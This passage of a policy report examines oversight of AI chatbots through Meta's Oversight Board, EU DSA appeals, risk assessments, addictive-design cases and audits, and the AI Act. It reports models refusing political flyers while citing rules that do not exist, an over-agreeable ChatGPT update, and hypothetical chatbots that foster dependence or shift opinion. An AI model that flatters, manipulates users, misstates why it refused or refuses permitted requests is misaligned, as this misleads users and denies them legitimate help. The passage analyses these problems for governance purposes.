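3. A panel of five, including someone from the region concerned, receives the history of the case and Meta's reasons. It can ask Meta for more information and consult outside experts.
4. The full Board reviews the panel's draft. It aims to publish a decision within 90 days of announcing the case, or within 30 days if the case is urgent.
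5. Meta must carry out the ruling on the post. The Board can also recommend wider changes, which Meta has to answer within 60 days but may reject.

Meta can also ask the Oversight Board for a policy advisory opinion on a general question, but that advice is not binding either. The Board's decisions therefore bind Meta only on particular posts and, more recently, accounts. In its first case about a disabled account, the Board upheld Meta's ban but raised wider human rights concerns.

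The bylaws also exclude messages and everything on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram Direct, unless Meta decides otherwise. The Board's remit therefore excludes even conversations with Meta's own chatbot on WhatsApp.

### What the Board has changed

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), by Board members Yoshino and Lemos, reports that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions. By comparison, Meta received over 7 million appeals in February 2024 alone from people whose posts it had removed under its hateful conduct rules. The Board can directly correct only a tiny fraction of Meta's mistakes, so its wider influence depends mostly on its recommendations.

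Published figures for how many of the Oversight Board's recommendations Meta has carried out are hard to compare. The Board's five-year report states that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The Board's 2024 annual report gives 74% of 317, but this includes recommendations still in progress and those Meta describes as work it already does. Yoshino and Lemos include partial adoption in their 75%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives 80% of 326, which includes recommendations Meta has only promised to explore. The share Meta has fully carried out is probably lower than any of these figures.

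Some of the changes were substantial. Since 2024, Meta has told users which rule it thinks a removed post broke. After Meta relaxed its treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", the Board's data team found a 19.5% increase in daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views. But the Board also asked Meta to publish the data it uses to judge how accurately it enforces its rules on violence and incitement, and Meta has not done so.

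The Board's work on "cross-check" is more relevant to chatbots because the Board examined a system rather than a single post. Under cross-check, Meta gave prominent users' posts extra reviews before removing them, which could leave harmful material online for weeks. After a whistleblower revealed the programme, the Board obtained information from Meta and issued an advisory opinion with 32 recommendations, which Meta did not have to follow. Meta changed how it chose and audited the accounts that qualified. It also reported that resolution times for 90% of review tasks fell by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023.

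Even a decision about a single post can take months. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an AI-generated video in which a Scottish councillor appeared to make an inflammatory remark about refugees. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026) reports that the councillor and another person reported the video, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review. The Board ordered its removal on 17 September 2026, about ten months after it was posted. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) says the video contained hate speech against refugees.

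### Appeals under the DSA

EU law gives users of online platforms a right to appeal whether or not the company has set up a board. Article 20 of the DSA requires platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Users can contest the removal or demotion of a post, the suspension of an account, or a refusal to act on a notice. Platforms must not leave the outcome entirely to automated systems.

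Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide and may charge the user no more than a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision.

Platforms do not always co-operate with outside appeals bodies. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body certified in Ireland and started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust, published its first transparency report in September 2025. It had received nearly 10,000 disputes and issued more than 1,500 decisions, over three quarters of them against the platform. These include default rulings for the user, which the body issues when a platform fails to supply the disputed content, so the share does not show how often platforms' moderation decisions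 were wrong.

Missing evidence would be a smaller problem in some chatbot disputes, because a user could submit her own transcript. But she could not supply the system prompt or filter settings that produced the answer, so the appeals body would still need the provider's help to find out why she received it.

But chatbot users may have no right to use these procedures. Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, so within ChatGPT they would at most cover public custom GPTs.

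### Decisions a chatbot user could appeal

An appeals body could easily handle a suspended account. The user knows about the suspension, the provider can name the rule it applied, and a successful appeal can restore the account. A custom bot that the provider removed from a public gallery is much the same, because it has an author who wants it back.

Users can also see a refusal, but they may not be able to find out what caused it. When the Oversight Board asked ten models for political flyers and poems, some refused without explanation and others cited law, safety or company policy. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about a leader of a freer country. The Board warns that such explanations are not reliable evidence of why a model refused. A user who appeals against the rule cited in a refusal may therefore be contesting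 a rule that does not exist.

The Board recommends that providers tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has led to a refusal or influenced an answer. This would give users something to appeal, including answers that the provider deliberately softened. It would not help with a slant the model picked up from its training data without the provider's knowledge.

Appeals to a board may also take too long to help. A user who wants a flyer for Saturday's protest will rephrase the request or try another chatbot long before a board chooses her case. Her appeal could still help others if it led the provider to change a faulty filter. But the Oversight Board may take about three months just to select a case, and the filter may change in that time anyway, as Copilot's election filter did.

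### Answers that nobody appeals

People who appeal have mostly lost something they wanted. Suppose a provider makes its companion chatbot less affectionate to reduce dependence. Users who miss the old personality will complain. The man in case B had no reason to complain about the earlier version because he was content with it, though it may have harmed him. A provider or board that treated appeals as a measure of harm would conclude that the safer version was worse.

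There is also a commercial incentive in the same direction. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel, a member of the Oversight Board writing in a personal capacity, notes that likability is a source of engagement, attachment and revenue for Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. She criticises Anthropic's published principles for Claude because they give users no way to appeal. She wants people to be able to contest harmful answers, unexplained refusals and "patterns of error". A complaint about a pattern would suit case B better than a complaint about one reply, but somebody would still have to notice the pattern. In case C, the pattern exists only across users, who cannot see each other's conversations.

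Suppose the man did complain, and a board ruled that one of the chatbot's replies had encouraged him to stay at home. On social media, a ruling on one picture can affect thousands of posts, because Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have judged to break its rules and automatically removes matching copies. This also repeats mistakes, as when Meta wrongly banked a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. A chatbot's next reply would use different words and answer a different question, so there would be nothing to match. The ruling would be a useful precedent only if the provider turned it into a general instruction for the model and checked that the model followed it.

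The head teacher in case A would have a better chance, because she has a specific false claim to complain about. A board could order the provider to stop the model from repeating it, much as the Munich court ordered Google.

Confidentiality is also a problem. The Oversight Board publishes its reasons, and outsiders can compare them with its description of the post. The file in case B would record four months of one man's meals, quarrels and doubts about his friends, who never agreed to let a board read about them. A board hearing the appeal could publish a summary, but readers would have to trust it. It could also publish general findings from many such files, but that would be closer to research than to deciding an appeal.

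### Boards that rule on the model

A board with wider powers could rule on a chatbot's instructions, updates or product features. It might forbid the chatbot to discourage users from seeing friends, delay an update until the provider had tested its effect on opinion, or order the removal of a feature that pleads with users when they try to leave. Each ruling would apply to later conversations, and the board could issue it without a complaint about a particular reply.

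The cross-check opinion is a partial precedent because it shows that a board can investigate a hidden system and get a company to change it. But the Oversight Board has more power over single posts than over systems. If an AI company copied that division, its board could order the company to restore a suspended account but could only advise on the update in case C. To address persuasion and dependence, the board would need binding powers over the system.

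A board for case C would also need evidence from inside the company. The Board tested the ten models through ordinary commercial interfaces, using an internet address in Australia. It could count their refusals but could not tell whether training data, deliberate restrictions or something else caused the differences, and it did not try to measure the effect on users. A board for case C would need the power to order a randomised comparison of the old and new models, and outside experts to check the experiment.

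Yoshino and Lemos propose independent bodies that would issue reasoned decisions on whether AI companies live up to their stated values. These bodies would have irrevocable funding, fixed-term members from around the world, published decisions, and a clear division between binding rulings and advice. The minimum conditions do not include access to internal data or the power to order tests. Without that access or power, a board could rule well on a refusal or a written policy, but it would have little evidence about effects that users cannot see.

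The Oversight Board's timetable would be too slow for model updates. If the Board takes the full 90 days to select a case and another 90 to decide it, and Meta then uses its 60 days to answer the recommendations, the reply arrives 240 days after the appeal. A chatbot provider might have replaced the model by then. A board could avoid some of this delay by reviewing tests before a release, or by issuing rules that apply to every later version. Either way, the board would have to choose its own subjects instead of waiting for appeals.

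Boards have an advantage over test results because someone has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. A board can publish its standard, explain why it applied, and record dissenting views. People who disagree can then argue with the reasons, which is difficult when a provider changes a model without announcing it.

It is less clear where the standard should come from. Yoshino and Lemos suggest using either the company's existing commitments or international human rights law. Human rights law is useful for judging political refusals because it deals extensively with restrictions on speech. It is less useful for deciding how warm a companion chatbot should be, or how often it should suggest that a user call a friend.

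### What AI companies have now

OpenAI set up an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*). Its members study subjects such as mental health, technology use and child development, so dependence falls within their expertise. The council only advises. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) promises regular meetings but adds that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". The announcement does not specify whether the council can see conversation data or publish its advice, or whether OpenAI must respond to that advice.

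OpenAI credits individual council members with influencing its parental controls, including which controls it built first and the tone of the alerts parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress. They gave this advice before the council formally existed. It may have improved the product, but it does not show what would happen if the council opposed something OpenAI wanted to do.

OpenAI also has a safety and security committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, which can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe. That power could help in case C if the committee considered a shift in opinion a safety problem. One of the company's critics told Fortune (2025) that he was "cautiously optimistic" if the committee could hire staff, but that its commitments might turn out to be "words on paper". A March 2026 article in Just Security points out that the committee does not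 publish its decisions. An article in Lawfare argues that internal committees are ineffective on their own, and recommends protecting their members from dismissal and changing their incentives.

Appointees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a majority on the company's board of directors. Yoshino and Lemos call the trust innovative but object that its governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders can override it through powers that are poorly understood. The trust can influence the company's priorities through the directors it appoints, but it does not hear complaints from users.

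| Body | Power | Access to information | Independence | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding on posts and accounts, advisory on policy | Case files and Meta's answers to questions | Irrevocable trust, but Meta decides on renewals | Changed user notices and cross-check |
| DSA dispute bodies | Non-binding decisions | What users and platforms submit | Certified by a regulator | Platforms can reverse decisions, but need not |
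| OpenAI's expert council | Advice | Meetings with staff; no stated right to data | OpenAI assembled it | Members influenced parental controls and alerts |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Can stop a release | Company safety information | Part of OpenAI's governance | No published decisions |
| Anthropic's trust | Appoints directors | Not public | One-year terms; shareholders can override it | Its appointees hold a board majority |

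None of these bodies combines binding power over a chatbot's behaviour with independence and a public record. *Just Security* proposes a wider network of oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and "user councils". Each body could catch problems the others missed, and a watchdog could raise a problem that no user had reported. But they would all depend on the provider for the same records, so adding more of them would not solve the problem of access.

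The Oversight Board wants to advise AI companies itself. In May 2026, it opened an inquiry into chatbots for 13- to 17-year-olds, which is meant to produce guidance for the industry (*Public Comments Portal*, 2026). In October, following its July test of political refusals, it published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

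Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the Board by July. AInauten's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* summarises another Engadget report, in which an unnamed source said some AI companies had privately signalled they were open to it. Meta had so far declined to let the process go ahead. The irrevocable trust protects the Board's money when the Board rules against Meta, but evidently does not let the Board choose which other companies it works with.

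## Risk assessment duties

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require the largest platforms and search engines to look for harms themselves, whereas an appeals body usually waits for a complaint. The harms they must look for include those that come from the design of the service rather than from any particular post.

### From identifying a risk to publishing the report

The duties form a yearly cycle:

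1. The company identifies risks that stem from the design of its service, from how the service and its algorithms work, or from how people use it. It must consider illegal content, fundamental rights, public debate, elections and public security. It must also consider gender-based violence, public health, minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.
2. It assesses how severe and how probable each risk is. Recital 79 suggests asking whether the harm could affect many people, whether it is reversible and how hard it would be to put right.
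3. It takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found, with regard to their effect on free expression. Article 35's list of possible measures begins with changes to the design of the service.
4. It repeats the assessment every year, and also before it launches any functionality likely to have a critical impact on the risks.
5. It sends the report to the European Commission and its national regulator, and later publishes a version that may leave out confidential information.

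Recital 83 mentions interface design that may "stimulate behavioural addictions". The European Board for Digital Services (2026), the national regulators' joint body, distinguishes a risk of harm from harm that has occurred. The duty to act begins with the risk, so nobody has to prove that a user has already been harmed.

However, the DSA does not define "systemic risk", set a scale for severity or list the measurements a company must make, so the company decides much of this itself.

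The public also has to wait for the results, because a company may delay publication until three months after it receives its yearly audit report. The first services to come under these rules assessed their risks in August 2023, and most people could not read the results until November 2024. OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT is due in January 2027, but the company may not have to publish it until the spring of 2028.

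### The addictive design cases

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission used these duties against TikTok in a case that did not depend on illegal content. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how these could harm users' well-being and had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also found that users could easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and that parents needed time and skill to use the parental controls. The Commission wants TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective screen breaks, and change its recommendations.

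The European Commission made similar findings against Instagram and Facebook on 10 July. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded information about minors' use at night and failed to consider how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. The Commission suggested turning autoplay and infinite scroll off by default.

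TikTok and Meta both dispute the findings. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a TikTok spokesperson calling them "categorically false and entirely meritless". Meta told DW that its Teen Accounts already let parents block Instagram at night and limit it to 15 minutes a day. *Meta preliminarily found in breach of the DSA over addictive design* reports that 5Rights, a children's rights group, tested those accounts and found many of the features that drive engagement unchanged. Meta's and 5Rights' statements can both be true, because Meta is describing limits that parents can set, while 5Rights and the Commission object to the default settings for teenagers.

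A third case, announced on 6 November, is the closest precedent for case B. It concerns TikTok's "For You" feed, which recommends more of whatever a user has watched, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026) reports that officials deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. One "what I eat in a day" video may be harmless, but they argued that hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable person's mental health. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and concluded that TikTok's technique for varying the feed was ineffective and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. TikTok rejected these findings too, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed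 over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

In the two addictive design cases, the Commission relied on the companies' risk reports, internal data and documents, and answers to its questions, as well as published research and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction. So far it has published only summaries of its findings. These contain no estimate of how much compulsive use each feature causes, so outsiders cannot yet judge how strong the evidence is.

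By early December 2026 the Commission had not made a final decision in any of the three cases. It has shown that it will punish a poor risk assessment. In July it fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million (Chapman, 2026, *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*), but that case was about illegal products.

Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta findings contestable. Article 35 lets companies choose their own measures, provided these are effective, but the Commission is asking for changes to particular features. Companies can also invoke their freedom to conduct a business. X did so in 2025 when the Commission objected to its paid "blue checks", and the Commission answered that changing them would leave the essence of X's business intact (Isola, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*,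 2026). The Commission will find it harder to give that answer about infinite scroll, because a company that sells advertising earns more when people keep scrolling.

The cases have also been slow. The Commission opened its investigation of Meta in May 2024 and took more than two years to reach preliminary findings, long enough for a chatbot provider to replace its model several times.

### Chatbots in the regulators' 2026 report

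Each year the national regulators and the Commission publish an overview of the most prominent systemic risks. The second edition, of 1 July 2026, mentions chatbots only briefly. It lists their possible effects on minors' mental well-being as a concern, alongside the spread of child sexual abuse material. It treats generative AI mainly as something that can worsen the risks of existing platforms. This is understandable because the overview covers the year to 16 February 2026, when the 23 designated platforms and two designated search engines did not yet include ChatGPT.

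The regulators' description of compulsive use applies more directly to case B. They write that compulsive use may impair people's sleep, attention, and control over their time and goals. They also warn that a business model built on maximising time spent may lead companies to choose riskier designs. However, the European Board for Digital Services says its overview is not guidance on compliance and does not endorse any measure as good practice, so it gives OpenAI no template for assessing a chatbot.

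### What a chatbot's assessment would examine

A chatbot has no exact equivalent of infinite scroll, because the conversation normally stops until the user types something. Other features can still encourage people to continue or return. A provider would need to name the risk each feature poses and choose a measurement that could detect it.

| Feature | Risk it may drive | Measurement that could show it |
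|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier conversations | Dependence, as the chatbot becomes harder to replace | How many areas of life users bring to it, in random groups with and without memory |
| Personas | Attachment, and distress at losing the character | Sadness at parting and failed attempts to cut down, compared between warmer and cooler versions |
| Flattery | Poorer judgment, and less patience with friends who disagree | How often the model sides with the person asking when testers describe the same quarrel from each side |
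| Closing questions | Longer sessions and less sleep | Session length, night use and completed tasks, with the questions on and off |
| Advertising | Persuasion that serves the advertiser | What users choose with and without advertisements, and how many recognise the paid part |

The evidence for these risks is strongest for personas, where Kirk and colleagues experimented with warmer and colder versions of a model. Memory seems more worrying for dependence than for persuasion, because personal information added little to persuasion in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. However, they did not test a chatbot that had gathered information about its user over months.

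Time spent is not enough to assess the risk from questions a chatbot asks at the end of its answers. A question such as "Shall I draft the reply for you?" may prolong a session because it is useful. Suppose a provider turns these questions off for 100,000 randomly chosen users, and their average session falls from 12 minutes to 10. If those users complete as many tasks as everyone else, the questions were mostly adding time. If they complete fewer, the questions were helping, and the provider would have to weigh that benefit against any loss of sleep.

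A remedy that suits a video feed may also fail in a chatbot. The Commission wants TikTok to recommend videos according to what users explicitly ask for and to rely less on how long they watch. A chatbot provider that followed the same principle might train its model on the answers users rate highly. This could make the model too agreeable, because people often like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. The company said giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

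Besides influencing what people buy, advertising can make every extra minute of use profitable, which gives the provider a motive to keep the other features listed in the table. Subscriptions create a weaker form of this motive, since users who feel attached are less likely to cancel.

### Case B: a pattern without a bad message

The man's four months with the chatbot fall under the risk to mental well-being, even if no one can point to a bad reply. The Commission has already treated night use and frequent opening of an app as signs of compulsive use, and a chatbot provider can measure both from its logs. The provider cannot distinguish dependence from heavy use with logs alone, so it would also have to survey a sample of users.

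Rating the risk is hard because Article 34 does not specify whether probability means the chance that a given user is harmed or the chance that any user is. A company can therefore choose the meaning that gives the lower rating. Suppose 0.15% of the 185.6 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function were dependent, the invented rate used earlier for a companion chatbot. That would be about 278,000 people. The provider could call dependence improbable because it affects only one user in 670, or almost certain because a service of that size is bound to have some dependent users.

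The TikTok and Meta findings suggest that a message after an hour's use, which the man can dismiss with one tap, would be too weak, because it is very close to the screen-time tools the Commission criticised. Dropping closing questions by default, or making the model advise less readily on trivial decisions, would change the design itself. The provider could then repeat its survey to see whether the share of dependent users had fallen.

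A good assessment could reduce the number of people who end up like this man, but it would not identify him or give him a remedy. It would help ChatGPT users only if the duties cover conversations without a web search, which is disputed. It would not help users of a companion app too small for designation.

### Case C: an update that moves opinion

Article 34 covers public debate and elections, so OpenAI would have to consider the risk that an update shifts opinion. It is less clear whether it must do so before launch, because the duty to assess a change in advance applies to new "functionalities". The Commission is investigating X over the addition of Grok, which users could see was new. But a retrained model behind the same text box looks like the old one, and a provider could argue that it has not added any functionality.

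The purpose of the rule supports the opposite reading, because an update can change the risk without changing the interface, as the comparison of two GPT-4o versions showed. If the provider's reading prevails, the provider can leave an update unassessed until the yearly assessment. By then it may have withdrawn the old model, and nobody will be able to compare the two.

A provider could avoid this by keeping a small random group on the old version. If 1% of case C's ten million users kept it, the group would have 100,000 people, and fewer than 5% of them would have to reply to provide the roughly 4,350 answers needed. The comparison would still be misleading if the update changed who was willing to answer.

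Large companies already run experiments of this kind. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that when TikTok made design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, it withheld the changes from a control group of about 10% of its users. The control group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. Such comparisons are feasible, but they can be dangerous. Keeping people on an older model for a few weeks, when nobody knows which version is better, is easier to defend than denying them a protection the company expects to work.

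The experiment would measure the shift but not show whether it was a "negative effect" on public debate, because Article 34 sets no standard for what a fair answer contains.

### The AI Act's rules on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also addresses manipulation by banning some practices outright and requiring developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit people because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic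 situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Unlike the DSA's risk duties, these bans apply to chatbots of any size, including a small companion app. National authorities were originally responsible for enforcing them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that its AI Office should supervise chatbots developed by the same company as their underlying model, such as ChatGPT.

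The bans would be difficult to apply to case B. Recital 29 helps because it recognises harm that accumulates over time. But polite and sensible replies are not obviously manipulative techniques, and a regulator would have to show that they impaired the man's decisions. The bans would apply more easily to a companion chatbot that pleads with users whenever they try to leave. Case C is harder still, because the regulator would need to connect the update to a harmful decision, and a three-point difference between groups does not identify anyone who made one.

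The second part of the AI Act comes closer to case C. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to assess and reduce those risks. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Unlike the DSA, the act therefore does not make the number of users decisive.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 and signed by OpenAI, explains how to comply. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Conversations with several exchanges are a particular concern in the code.

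This definition covers effects on a population, and signatories must assess a model before releasing it. Both would help in case C. But the word "strategic" may exclude a slant that nobody planned. Dependence is not one of the four risks, so signatories would assess it only if they identified it in their wider search for systemic risks.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

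The two laws also overlap when a model is part of a designated platform or search engine. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the DSA's risk process is then presumed to satisfy the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. A weak DSA assessment of ChatGPT could therefore weaken supervision under both laws.

### Companies grading their own products

Critics object that these duties let the company choose the questions and the evidence, and then judge its own performance. The record so far largely supports them. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law reviewed three rounds of assessments, from 2023 to 2025, by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Its *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (EDRi, 2026) describes reports of more than 100 pages with vague statements of risk, irrelevant or missing data, and unsupported claims.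 The Center could not tell whether consulting outside groups had changed anything.

That review concentrated on fundamental rights, but the treatment of well-being has similar faults. Meta does not list well-being as a separate risk. It argues that health effects are relevant to every risk and considers them when it scores severity. Isola found that Meta's reports contain no dedicated analysis of features that encourage compulsive use.

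TikTok does have a category for online engagement, but its 2025 report gave the whole category one set of ratings (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). TikTok rated severity "medium-high" and probability "likely", and it lowered the overall risk from "medium-high" to "medium" after accounting for its own measures. The same ratings cover long sessions, repetitive videos and comparison with other people, for both adults and minors, so they don't show how the risk differs by problem or age group.

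TikTok justified the lower grade partly by citing the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main measure against repetition applies to videos it allows, so the number of removals does not show whether that measure worked. A chatbot provider could make the same mistake by citing the number of accounts it had closed as evidence that fewer users were dependent on the chatbot.

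Repeating the assessments has brought some improvement. None of the ten risks in TikTok's 2023 report explicitly covered excessive use. In 2024, a few months after the European Commission opened proceedings against it, the company added a category that included online well-being. Isola thinks regulatory pressure probably played a part. But on 3 December 2026 the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that the risk of scam advertisements had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly assessments.

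Even a vague assessment can be useful to a regulator. Commission officials pointed out that TikTok had itself identified some of the problems with its feed, which makes it harder for the company to claim that nobody could have foreseen them. This also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the next report vague. Internal documents, such as those disclosed in American lawsuits, may be franker because they were not written for publication.

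The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law wants the Commission to specify which data companies must disclose, and Chapman calls for specific metrics for specific risks. Standard survey questions and randomised comparisons would work for measuring dependence here, as they would in transparency reports. Auditors would then have figures to check each year, whereas they now rely mostly on the company's own description of its methods.

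Fixed metrics also give companies a reason to improve the number without fixing the problem. If the Commission measured only night use, a provider could lock the chatbot from midnight until six, and the man in case B could consult it just as often during the day. Asking users about their lives as well as counting their hours would make such workarounds harder.

The Commission is also pursuing rules that do not depend on self-assessment. Its proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would bar platforms from choosing content for children based solely on engagement signals. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation inspired this provision. A regulator can check compliance with such a rule more easily than it can dispute a platform's rating of its own risk as "medium". But lawmakers have to know which features to regulate, and most of the experiments that could show whether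 to regulate a chatbot's memory, flattery or closing questions have not been done.

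## Independent audits under the Digital Services Act

In the yearly audit under Article 37 of the DSA, the auditor has a legal right to see all the evidence behind a company's ratings of its own risks, while outsiders see little of it. The audit could therefore examine harms that leave no public trace, such as dependence. But auditors have used their access cautiously and have often given no conclusion on the duties that matter most for chatbots.

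### What auditors can see and decide

The company chooses the auditor and pays for the audit, which creates a conflict of interest. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, is meant to limit it. A firm cannot do the audit if it has sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, and it must promise not to sell any in the following 12. Its fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

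The company must open its data and premises to the auditor and answer questions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules and extends this access to personal data, staff, algorithms and testing environments. One of its explanatory paragraphs covers applications built on large language models, "such as chat functionalities". Another recommends simulated environments and adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

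An audit has six steps:

1. The company describes its internal controls and hands over the measurements and benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance.
2. The auditor sets the audit criteria, the standards for judging each duty, on the basis of those benchmarks.
3. The auditor examines the controls and other evidence. It must run its own tests where it has reasonable doubts or thinks tests are necessary.
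4. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. It needs "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, and must explain any failure to reach it. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.
5. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the company has one month to reply. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures.
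6. The company publishes the audit and its reply within three months of receiving the audit, and may leave out confidential information.

A negative opinion carries no penalty. The Commission can take it into account, but needs its own findings to impose a fine.

The second step is weak for risks that have no agreed measure, such as dependence, because the auditor could adopt a provider's overly strict definition.

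### The first audits

Companies had to publish the first audit reports by 28 November 2024, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. Albert counts 19 audits in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, 17 of them by three large accounting firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte. Every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion (Compact, 2026).

The overall opinion is a crude measure because a single failure makes it negative. All five of Google's audited services received a negative opinion in the second audit, though Google pointed out that EY had found them compliant with 331 of 352 obligations, or 94%.

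The reports themselves are long and repetitive. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, criticises five practices:

- Skipping duties under investigation. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including those on risk assessment, manipulative design and minors, because the Commission was already investigating.
- Leaving the law to the company. EY mostly used the DSA's own wording as its criteria and added Meta's definitions. Under one of these, a user "frequently" posts plainly illegal material only after seven violations in a year, and then faces a 24-hour block. EY did not discuss whether that was strict enough.
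- Testing very little. To check whether Facebook confirms receipt of notices, EY described inspecting one submission. CCDH's small test of OpenAI's reporting form used 20.
- Checking the procedure of a risk assessment but not its substance. EY inspected the criteria YouTube used to score probability and severity, but its report does not show whether it questioned them.
- Avoiding algorithms. EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithmic systems. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements.

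Leaving algorithms out of an audit would weaken it most when the service is a chatbot. An auditor who ignores YouTube's recommendation algorithms can still check its notices, appeals and advertising records, but the model is most of the service in ChatGPT's case. An auditor who gave no assurance about the model could confirm that OpenAI had completed a risk assessment, but not that the assessment was right about the effects of talking to the model.

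The auditors' methods explain part of the problem. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors relied on techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing staff. Auditors who use these techniques assume that a control that works today will also work tomorrow, which is reasonable for an accounting ledger but not for an algorithm that responds differently to each user. A company's explanations can also be wrong. The paper cites research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to some accounts, although those accounts had never commented on anything.

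### X changes its auditor

FTI Consulting, which audited X, by contrast gave conclusions on the risk duties even though the Commission had opened an investigation of X in December 2023. Several were negative. According to Albert, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had assessed data risks separately but could not produce the document. FTI also objected that X treated its policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people purely as a safeguard, when the policy could also be a source of risk.

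X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, partly because they might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. It hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit.

BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers the ten months to June 2025. It gives no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation, including the main risk duties. BDO said it could not design adequate tests because it had not obtained the documents behind the Commission's case.

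For another 14 provisions, BDO checked only how X had designed its procedures, not whether they worked, because X reported that no relevant event had occurred. One of these provisions requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post plainly illegal material, and X had apparently found no occasion to apply it in ten months.

The overall audit opinion on X was negative in both years, but for very different reasons. FTI had found failures, whereas BDO would have given a "positive with comments" opinion if it could have excluded the ten provisions. BDO's audit also gave X less to respond to. On out-of-court disputes, for example, X (2025) replied that BDO had recommended no measures.

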